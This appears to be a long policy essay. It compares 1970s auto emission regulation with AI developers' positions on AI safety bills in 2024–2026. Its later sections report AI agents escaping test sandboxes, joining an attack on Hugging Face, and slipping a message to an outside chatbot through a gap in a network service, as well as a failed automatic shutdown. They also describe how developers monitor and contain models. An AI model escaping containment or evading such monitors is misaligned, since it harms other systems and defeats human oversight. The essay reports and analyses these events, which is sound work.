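Congress knew that the companies might fail, so it included what one senator called a "realistic escape hatch". The head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could postpone the 1975 limits once, for one year. To get the delay, a company had to show that it had tried in good faith and that the technology was not available. The delay also had to be essential to the public interest, and it was ruled out if a National Academy of Sciences study had found that the technology existed. If the EPA granted the delay, it had to set interim limits at the same time, as strict as available technology allowed.

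### How Honda's engine worked

An engine makes carbon monoxide when its fuel burns with too little air. A lean mixture, which has plenty of air, avoids this. But a spark plug has trouble lighting a lean mixture, and unburned fuel goes out the tailpipe.

Honda solved the problem with a small second chamber next to the spark plug. A separate valve fed this chamber a richer mixture, which lit easily, and the flame then spread into the lean mixture in the main chamber. Honda called the engine the CVCC, for Compound Vortex Controlled Combustion. Remember Road's *Honda CVCC* explains how the design reduced all three pollutants. The lean mixture produced little carbon monoxide. Slow, steady burning limited nitrogen oxides by keeping the peak temperature down, and lasted long enough to burn most of the hydrocarbons.

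Most other companies were working on the catalytic converter, a container in the exhaust pipe with a coated surface on which pollutants burn off. It needed unleaded gasoline because lead covers the coating and stops it from working. Honda's engine needed neither the converter nor unleaded gasoline.

Soichiro Honda, the company's founder, announced in February 1971 that the company expected to meet the 1975 emission limits and would start production in 1973. His engineers had not yet worked out the details. According to Japanese Nostalgic Car's *50 YEAR CLUB*, he told them the company would go bankrupt if he waited for them to call the engine finished. Honda presented the engine in October 1972.

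The EPA tested several Hondas, and all met the 1975 limits "with ease". Honda also converted a Chevrolet Vega, a small General Motors car, and reported that it met the limits too and used less fuel than before. By the spring of 1973 Honda was reporting early success with full-size Chevrolets, though the EPA had not verified all of those results.

### What the court made of the EPA's forecast

The fight over the deadline had started before Honda showed its engine. In March and April 1972 Volvo, International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors applied for the extra year. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, refused all five in May.

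He had data on about 500 test cars. Only one had met the 1975 limits, and nobody had driven it the 50,000 miles over which a car had to keep meeting them. The EPA therefore had to forecast what the companies could achieve by 1975. It multiplied a car's emissions at 4,000 miles by a "deterioration factor" to estimate emissions at 50,000 miles.

That factor could decide whether a car passed. The EPA used 0.80 for hydrocarbons from Ford's cars, which meant that the cars would get cleaner with age, while the National Academy of Sciences had used 2.5. If a car emitted 0.3 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles, the EPA's factor would put its emissions at 0.24 grams per mile at 50,000 miles, and it would pass. The academy's factor would put them at 0.75 grams, nearly twice the limit of 0.41.

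Four companies appealed, and in February 1973 the court sent the decision back to the EPA. Leventhal rejected the carmakers' broadest argument, that "available" technology meant technology that existed when they applied. He ruled that the EPA could count on progress in the time that remained. But its forecast had to be reliable enough to outweigh the companies' tests, and Leventhal found that it relied on too many unexplained assumptions. To predict General Motors' results, for example, the EPA had combined the emissions of cars without converters with the performance of converters tested mainly on Fords.

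Leventhal also compared the consequences of the two possible mistakes. An unnecessary delay would do little harm to air quality, because the 1974 limits were already fairly strict. If the EPA refused the delay and the companies then failed to meet the limits, the law would in theory shut down an industry that supported about one in seven American jobs. Leventhal assumed the government would never do this and would instead relax the limits at the last minute.

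He thought this would be unfair to whichever company had tried hardest, which at the time seemed to be Ford. Emission controls made cars more expensive and less pleasant to drive. If the government relaxed the limits after Ford had equipped its factories to meet them, Ford would have to compete with cheaper, better-driving cars from companies that had done less. Buyers would not pay more for a cleaner car, because they got so little of the benefit. A company that leads on a public benefit depends on the regulator to hold its rivals to the same standard.

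The opinion never mentions Honda. Much of the evidence predated the engine's unveiling, but Leventhal's reading of the law would have limited Honda's importance anyway. He read it as requiring technology sufficient to meet the basic demand for new cars. The law allowed for fewer models and less choice, and he gave no weight to the "driving preferences of hot rodders". But a small company's success with small cars could not show that the industry could build ten million clean cars.

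### A year's delay and the first catalysts

Ruckelshaus held new hearings in March 1973, this time with Honda's results available. In his April 11 decision, which appears in the U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), he accepted the National Academy of Sciences' judgment that the CVCC seemed to be superior technology, especially because its emissions should stay low as the car aged. He also found that Mazda's maker, Toyo Kogyo, had met the limits with a rotary engine that used 15 to 17 percent more fuel than a conventional one.

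But he concluded that other carmakers would need well over five years to convert their equipment to Honda's design. Even Honda did not think anyone could build American cars with its system by 1975. Ford said widespread use was impossible before 1978 and a complete changeover would take a decade. Companies arguing for a delay had reason to give long estimates, but two machine-tool makers thought converting the industry to a completely new type of engine would take twelve years. General Motors, which was negotiating with Honda, still did not know exactly how the system worked.

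The decision therefore depended on catalysts, where General Motors had made the most progress. Six of its latest test cars had completed 50,000 miles. Three met the limits at the end and two came close. Ruckelshaus's staff calculated that General Motors could meet the 1975 limits on at least 93 percent of its sales, Ford on 55 percent, American Motors and International Harvester on 26 percent, and Chrysler on none. The industry-wide figure was 66 percent, which he did not consider enough to meet basic demand.

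Ruckelshaus was more worried about production. The carmakers warned that putting catalysts on every car at once could stop assembly lines. He said he might have discounted this warning if it had come only from them, but two suppliers of catalysts and their parts gave similar warnings, even though a delay would reduce their sales.

He granted the year and set two sets of interim limits, with the stricter ones for California, where about a tenth of new cars were sold:

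| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| Cars with no controls | 8.7 | 87 |
| National limit, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 |
| National interim limit, 1975 | 1.5 | 15 |
| California interim limit, 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Original limit for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 |

All 1975 cars sold in California would need catalysts, so every company would have to learn to make them. Ruckelshaus expected that most models sold elsewhere would not need them, but almost all carmakers installed catalysts that year, according to a study for the California Air Resources Board. General Motors had told the EPA that catalysts would not increase fuel use and might even reduce it slightly. That may have made them more attractive after oil prices jumped in late 1973.

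The deadlines for the original limits slipped much further. The Wall Street Journal's *Panel in House Sets Compromise On Car Exhaust* reported three delays before Congress revised the law in 1977. The full cut in hydrocarbons took effect in 1980 and the full cut in carbon monoxide in 1981. Congress also weakened the final limit for nitrogen oxides from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile.

### Deadlines that only Congress could move

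The same companies fought the emission limits and the passive restraint rule in the same years, which makes the two programs unusually easy to compare. In *Experiments in technology forcing*, Gerard and Lave (2007) argue that catalysts spread so much sooner than airbags because of politics and the way the two agencies carried out their rules, not because of differences in cost or complexity. Gerard and Lave stressed who could grant a delay in an earlier version of the argument, which Lee and colleagues summarize. NHTSA could postpone its own deadline and repeatedly did. The EPA could grant a one-year delay, but after that the companies had to persuade Congress.

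Lee and colleagues object that this treats the technology as a "black box". A company can introduce a device without having solved its problems, especially when it depends on suppliers for the difficult parts. They looked at patents from 1968 to 1998 and found that patenting in both emission control and car safety rose in the 1970s, fell in the 1980s and rose again in the 1990s. Regulation seems to have encouraged invention in both fields. But their count of safety patents also covers tires, windows and theft, so the trend is weak evidence of how close airbags were to being ready.

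Their objection is partly justified, since passenger airbags turned out to have a serious unsolved problem with children. But companies could have met the passive restraint rule with automatic belts, which Volkswagen was selling by 1975. Technical difficulty can't explain why most of them installed neither, so Gerard and Lave's explanation is better.

The date was in the statute, but it still wasn't firm. Senator Edmund Muskie, the law's main sponsor, had said during the debate that Congress would step in if a shutdown were near. Chrysler spent between a sixth and a tenth as much on emission control as Ford or General Motors did, and about a third as much in proportion to its sales. It also chose a catalyst supplier with little experience of the type it needed, largely to save about $5 a car. Hudson's *Regulator credibility* quotes a summary of Gerard and Lave's work, which suggests that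 Chrysler may have held back because it doubted that regulators would enforce the law. If so, it was right. Ruckelshaus had "serious reservations" about Chrysler's good faith but cleared it anyway, because a finding against it could have closed the company in 1975.

The interim limits probably mattered as much as the fixed date. When Ruckelshaus granted a delay, the companies still had to cut emissions to half the 1974 limits and start making catalysts. NHTSA, by contrast, accepted the ignition interlock when it postponed its rule in 1971, and the interlock did nothing to advance the airbag. Drivers also had less reason to resent catalysts, since they only had to buy unleaded gasoline.

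### How much difference Honda made

Honda's engine met the limits, which weakened the claim that nobody could. The companies that had asked for more time still got it, but Ruckelshaus used Honda's engine to criticize them. If they had begun work on such engines early in 1971, he wrote, large numbers of 1975 cars could probably have met the original limits. He admitted he had the benefit of hindsight and did not accuse them of delaying in bad faith.

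The deadline did more than Honda to put catalysts in cars. General Motors started running its test fleet around the spring of 1972, months before Honda unveiled the CVCC, and Ford already had a working arrangement with Engelhard, a leading catalyst maker. By early 1973 the companies were committing money to plants and tools for catalysts they had not finished designing, a risk they were unlikely to take without a deadline. Honda was responding to the same law, but it had little to write off, while the established carmakers had billions of dollars invested in conventional engines.

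An entrant can show a regulator that a standard is technically possible, but not how quickly much larger companies could convert their factories. Honda's engine would have been stronger evidence if the deadline had been later. Even Ford thought widespread use of the engine was possible by 1978, two years before the first of the original limits finally took effect.

Ruckelshaus wrote that strict limits would let the Honda engine "show its true strength in the marketplace", and he expected other companies to then copy it. The Civic CVCC did sell well, but mostly because it saved buyers money. Petrolicious' *The 1975 Honda Civic CVCC Was a Spark* reports that buyers came to Honda's dealers after the EPA named it the most fuel-efficient car in the country, at 28 miles per gallon in the city and 42 on the highway. The car was also relatively cheap, partly because it had no catalytic converter,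 and it ran on leaded gasoline. Most of Honda's competitors kept their conventional engines and added catalysts instead of copying Honda's design.

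## AI developers and the safety laws proposed for them, 2024–2026

When carmakers fought over airbag and exhaust rules, Congress had already passed laws that could keep cars that didn't meet standards off the market. As of early December 2026, it had passed no such law for AI. Companies, legislators and the White House were still arguing about whether to have one, what it should require, and whether states could write their own in the meantime.

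The companies with the most at stake are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), and Google (whose main AI laboratory is Google DeepMind). All three say they want regulation, but a company can favor regulation in general and still oppose the specific bills that legislators write. It can also back a bill that requires it to publish documents but could not stop it from releasing a model.

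### California's two bills

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and hire an outside auditor. It also prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage.

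OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the California AI safety bill introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener. In an August 2024 letter to Wiener, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle AI's national security risks. Wiener answered that the letter did not criticize any of the bill's provisions. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with all three, thought California should probably pass it.

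In July, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators dropped a planned state agency and sharply limited the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Companies would design their own precautions and be liable if a catastrophe showed that those precautions had been inadequate. The argument resembled the carmakers' case for performance standards, since nobody yet knew which precautions worked best. But a crash test measures the result before anyone is hurt, and AI had no equivalent test. Legislators made many of the changes Anthropic wanted, and in August its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

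Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53. The law requires large developers to publish a policy, called a safety framework, stating which risks they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a given level of danger. They must also report serious safety incidents, and they may not punish employees who raise concerns. The law does not ban the release of a dangerous model. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, as minor for these companies as the 1966 Act's $400,000 was for General Motors.

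Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had written to the governor in August 2025 asking California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a testing agreement with the federal government.

### Three more states

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Anthropic took no official position, but Jack Clark, a co-founder, complained that the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic then spoke well of the law.

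In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic openly took opposite sides on an Illinois bill, SB 3444. The bill would protect frontier developers from liability if their models caused 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI backed the bill and that the protection would extend to cases where AI helped someone make or use a biological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic opposed the bill, and one of its officials called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

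In September the companies split again, this time over a Massachusetts proposal to make developers have independent evaluators check their models for catastrophic risks every four months. Anthropic and safety groups supported it, while OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

| Bill | What it would do | OpenAI | Anthropic |
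|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Ban the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Opposed | Asked for changes, then leaned in favor |
| California SB 53 (signed 2025) | Make developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents | Asked that federal or European commitments count instead | Supported |
| Illinois SB 3444 (proposed 2026) | Protect developers from liability for catastrophes | Supported | Opposed |
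| Massachusetts proposal (2026) | Require outside evaluations every four months | Opposed | Supported |

Anthropic was friendlier to regulation than OpenAI in all four cases. But it was least sure about the only one of these bills that would have banned a release, even after legislators had weakened it.

### Preemption and campaign money

Many in the industry wanted Congress to block state AI laws. In comments to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI proposed that companies work voluntarily with the federal government and in return get relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. That spring, as part of President Trump's budget bill, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, with no federal safety rules to replace them.

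*Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Anthropic annoyed White House officials by lobbying members of Congress to vote against the bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the bill's ban on state AI laws. A second attempt to pass a ban, through the annual defense bill, failed in December, and Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

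AI companies were asking for a single national standard without a regulator, whereas the 1966 Act had given carmakers both at once.

Later proposals offered federal rules in exchange for blocking some state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would set rules on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblowers and outside verification, and would place a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* notes that the transparency and auditing rules would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about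 the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). LawAI, a legal research group, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

People in the industry also spent heavily on elections. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments. It favors one national AI policy over separate state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own funds for state races. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.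 These sums are much larger than any in the airbag record. Henry Ford II's contributions to Nixon, by Nader's count, would be worth less than half a million dollars today.

### How governments gained power over releases

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which AI companies would let the government examine their top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

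Less than two weeks later, the government showed that it could stop a model anyway. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic re-released them on July 1. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

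The strongest US action against a frontier model came from a law that Congress had not written for AI. NHTSA had to publish its airbag proposals, answer comments and defend its reasons in court. A company facing an improvised export order has much less procedure to rely on. LawAI argued that the June episode showed the need for a transparent process with a sound legal basis. The episode also gives companies a self-interested reason to want a statute, because a law defining when the government may block a model would also limit that power.

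The European Union's AI Act began imposing duties on makers of general-purpose models in August 2025. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply, but Meta refused. The European Commission could not enforce the duties until August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

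The Commission may soon use these powers. In December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing, so the first large case may depend on whether the law applies to what a company does before it releases a model.

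### What the companies asked Congress for

The developers published their own plans for a federal law that summer. OpenAI released a blueprint on June 2, the week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic followed on June 10 with *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which proposed letting the government stop or discourage the release of any model with a "significant risk" of causing a catastrophe. According to Axios (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026), the ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

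The Decoder reports that Anthropic's framework would require developers to publish a safety framework, issue a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. They would have to hire an independent evaluator with no other financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would keep companies from choosing the most lenient one. Congress would override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strict.

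By mid-July Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, had published a plan too. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all wanted independent testing and an American-led body to set standards. They disagreed about how large a role the federal government should play, which was also the hardest question for Congress.

In September, Senate majority leader John Thune, his fellow Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating an AI bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also override state AI laws and let the government block the release of some models, though companies could challenge that decision in court. The main dispute was over who would run the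 safety tests. According to *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026), Trump, unlike Thune, saw no role for Congress.

Semafor reported that frontier developers were commenting on the senators' text before the public could see it. By the end of the month the talks had stopped. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports Cruz as saying that the parties still had no agreement and that a committee could not take up a bill until after the November election. Newsquawk (2026), a financial news service, relayed another explanation from the Washington outlet Punchbowl, that the senators had been close to proposing a bill but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Anthropic may have wanted a stronger bill or a weaker one, but in either case a company that the law would govern was apparently able to delay it.

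### Anthropic's leaked draft

On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test the models and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Developers could pay the evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws.

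Anthropic's draft took the figures of 50 people and $1 billion from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the risks that companies must plan for and describe. The draft used them instead to limit when the government could act, and it also required the risk to be imminent. Imminence is difficult to show for an unreleased model. An evaluator might show that a model can help design a biological weapon without being able to show that anyone is about to use it that way.

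Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Obernolte and Trahan, and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. The June export order supports the second point, since the Commerce Department did not have to prove an imminent catastrophe before it acted. Whether a new law would have prevented such orders depends on how it dealt with export controls.

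Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, defended the draft in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said policymakers had asked what the June framework would look like as a bill. The draft left out some things the company would like in law, partly because newer ideas, such as slowing AI development, were not ready for legislation. Mowshowitz, a commentator who favors strict rules, replied that a company circulating a bill is telling Congress what it will settle for. In response to the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

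Cimino's explanation is plausible but incomplete. Companies often ask for less than they want in order to get something passed. In June, however, Anthropic had already asked for power over models with a "significant" risk of catastrophe, so changing that to "imminent" weakened an existing proposal rather than leaving out a new one.

### Three calls on one day

On November 30, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for limits on AI within hours of each other. They asked for quite different things, though *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described them as begging to be slowed down or stopped.

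Amodei (2026) made the most specific request. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI systems building their own successors, and control over the overall pace of development. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The law would also let the government block training or releases. Amodei still considered a complete halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable.

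The essay also reversed parts of the October draft, or at least how people had read it. In passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly be a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. That would avoid the result in *Geier*, where a federal rule that gave carmakers a choice of devices kept a lawsuit against Honda from reaching a jury.

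In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, as a way to keep people in charge while companies go on building smarter AI. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that the post did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what the penalty would be for breaking the rules. Standard 208 had all three from the start, but its crash test still took years to get right.

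Hassabis supported regulation in general, endorsing a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. OpenAI's proposal would in principle stop a release, but it was not a bill. Only Amodei asked for a law that could stop a release, and its text had not been written yet.

### Whether the companies want rules that protect them

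Critics have long suspected that frontier developers want regulation because it would help them. Economists use the term regulatory capture when an industry has so much influence over its regulation that the rules serve the industry. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, said Amodei's November plan was an obvious example. Sacks argued that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that large companies can absorb but startups cannot.

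Among companies the rules cover, the same compliance cost takes a larger share of revenue from smaller ones. If the requirements cost $10 million a year, that would be 2 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but 0.02 percent for one that takes in $50 billion. The usual answer is to exempt small companies. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's June framework applied only to models that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train, and only if the developer had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. If the November plan kept those thresholds, a startup adapting a small model for business customers would not have to comply.

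But a law that exempts small companies will have trouble covering every dangerous model. Safety advocates worry about smaller models too, especially ones that anyone can download and modify. Newsom cited a similar concern when he vetoed SB 1047.

A slowdown could also help whoever is ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He objected to letting the industry police itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay that began his campaign, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had long argued for regulation, even when people accused it of seeking regulatory capture.

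The companies' behavior doesn't fit the idea that they want rules to keep out rivals. Google and OpenAI opposed the Massachusetts evaluations, which they could easily afford and should have welcomed if expensive rules protected incumbents. Anthropic's fight against preemption in 2025 also lost it goodwill at the White House and left it facing more state laws.

The evidence that companies want to shape the rules is much stronger. OpenAI asked California to accept commitments that OpenAI could make elsewhere. Anthropic wrote a bill that limited the government's power to block Anthropic's own models, and companies commented on the Senate draft while it was still secret. None of this is unusual in Washington, and legislators need technical advice. It also doesn't require bad faith, since people at Anthropic may sincerely fear both dangerous models and a government that blocks models for political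 reasons. But it makes the company's support for a law a poor guide to whether the law is strict enough.

### Carmakers and AI developers compared

AI developers have used some of the carmakers' methods. The clearest is substituting a weaker measure, as carmakers did with the ignition interlock and the detachable automatic belt. In both California and New York, a disclosure law replaced a bill that would have banned dangerous releases. On the day the Senate talks stalled in September 2026, the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. VandeHei and Allen wrote two months later that there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

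A substitute can still help if it prepares companies for the stricter rule. The interim emission limits of 1975 did this, but the interlock did not. Disclosure laws probably fall between these two. They don't make a model safer by themselves, but they create incident reports, and written commitments that a regulator could later enforce. Regular outside evaluations would help more because they would build a group of people able to test these models.

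Delay has mattered less so far than it did with airbags, mainly because American law has set few deadlines that a company could ask to postpone. Cost forecasts have also mattered less. Ford and General Motors gave NHTSA prices for a specific device, and later studies could show which were too high. OpenAI warned that SB 1047 would drive talent out of California but gave no figure, and nobody could check the warning because the bill was vetoed.

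The greatest difference is that leaders of AI companies publicly ask for the government to have the power to block their products. No carmaker asked Congress for that. General Motors came closest with its 1970 plan to put air cushions in every car, which it dropped as the date approached. Supporting a law that doesn't exist yet likewise commits a company to little. Brockman helped fund a campaign against the sponsor of a state safety law, then signed OpenAI's call for limits about a year later. He may have changed his mind, or he may object only to states setting the limits.

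In 1971 carmakers told the White House that they could accept the revised airbag rule, while planning to say in public that they needed more time. In 2026 Anthropic did the reverse, calling for stricter rules in its public essays than in the bill it showed to Congress in private.

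## Costly safety measures AI developers have taken without a law

Stopping a training run, delaying a product or turning customers away costs a company more than calling for a law. Frontier developers did all three in 2026, although no statute required them to.

### OpenAI's first pause

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke out of their sandbox, a test environment cut off from the internet. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that thousands of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped. Hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

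OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI made these measures public on August 18, after the two-week pause had ended, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned training run was still on hold at that point.

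OpenAI's reasons were the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra, a model it was about to release, might reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no dollar figure for either. The pause kept Astra off the market only briefly. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and needed stronger safeguards, and by September 11 it was on sale. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that customers used Astra so heavily that OpenAI ran short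 of computing power and stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

### The second pause and a delayed product

On September 20 an agent training on a search task used a gap in the service that translates web addresses to send a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. Under the procedure OpenAI had announced in August, staff had to pause the activity unless they established within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. But the automatic shutdown failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), and the run continued for two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

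OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models, and running them with tools, until October 1. It abandoned the affected run and planned a new one with more work on the model's behavior. The stoppage applied only to internal research. ChatGPT and the service that lets other companies build on OpenAI's models kept working, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). The 11-day stoppage took up research time and probably delayed later models, but OpenAI lost no current sales.

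On September 28, OpenAI postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised security concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that improvement against the risk of unauthorized behavior. Persistence is a large part of what customers pay for in an agent, so the safety problem was closely tied to the product's appeal.

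### Training without the internet

In October, OpenAI said it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, described the full arrangement. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes three barriers around a model in training. A sandbox limits what the model may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computers, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI repeatedly has teams of its strongest models look for a way through these barriers.

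A central system called the Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the machinery that produces the output, so it works even if a researcher has not built a stop function into a program. If the Control Room breaks down, the output stops too. This fixes what went wrong on September 20.

OpenAI removes its strictest barriers before the public gets the model. Once its staff start using the model for their daily work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI acknowledges that this is a large change in risk, and at this stage relies mainly on filters, constant monitoring and earlier tests of the model's behavior. A programming assistant is of little use without access to the code, so OpenAI accepts more risk as soon as isolation would stop people from using the model.

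At OpenAI, a model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. The company's safety advisory group can examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Outside testers examine the most capable models before release, but OpenAI decides whether to release them.

### What the safeguards cost in computing power

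OpenAI said its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models being monitored. Simple detectors check every token (a word or piece of a word) that a model produces and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which use more computing power. These read the model's actions and any reasoning it has written down. The total therefore depends a good deal on how often the detectors flag something, and OpenAI said it varied from task to task.

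eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* treats this as a 20 percent increase in computing during development, which goes too far. The figure applies only to inference, the computing a model does when it produces output, and training also uses computing to update the model. If inference took up half the computing in a run, monitoring all of it would add 10 percent to the total. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost directly to customers.

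This spending also does not guarantee that developers will know a model's goals. Fortune (2026) pointed out in August that a model's written reasoning is not always an accurate account of its goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that the company knew this and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions.

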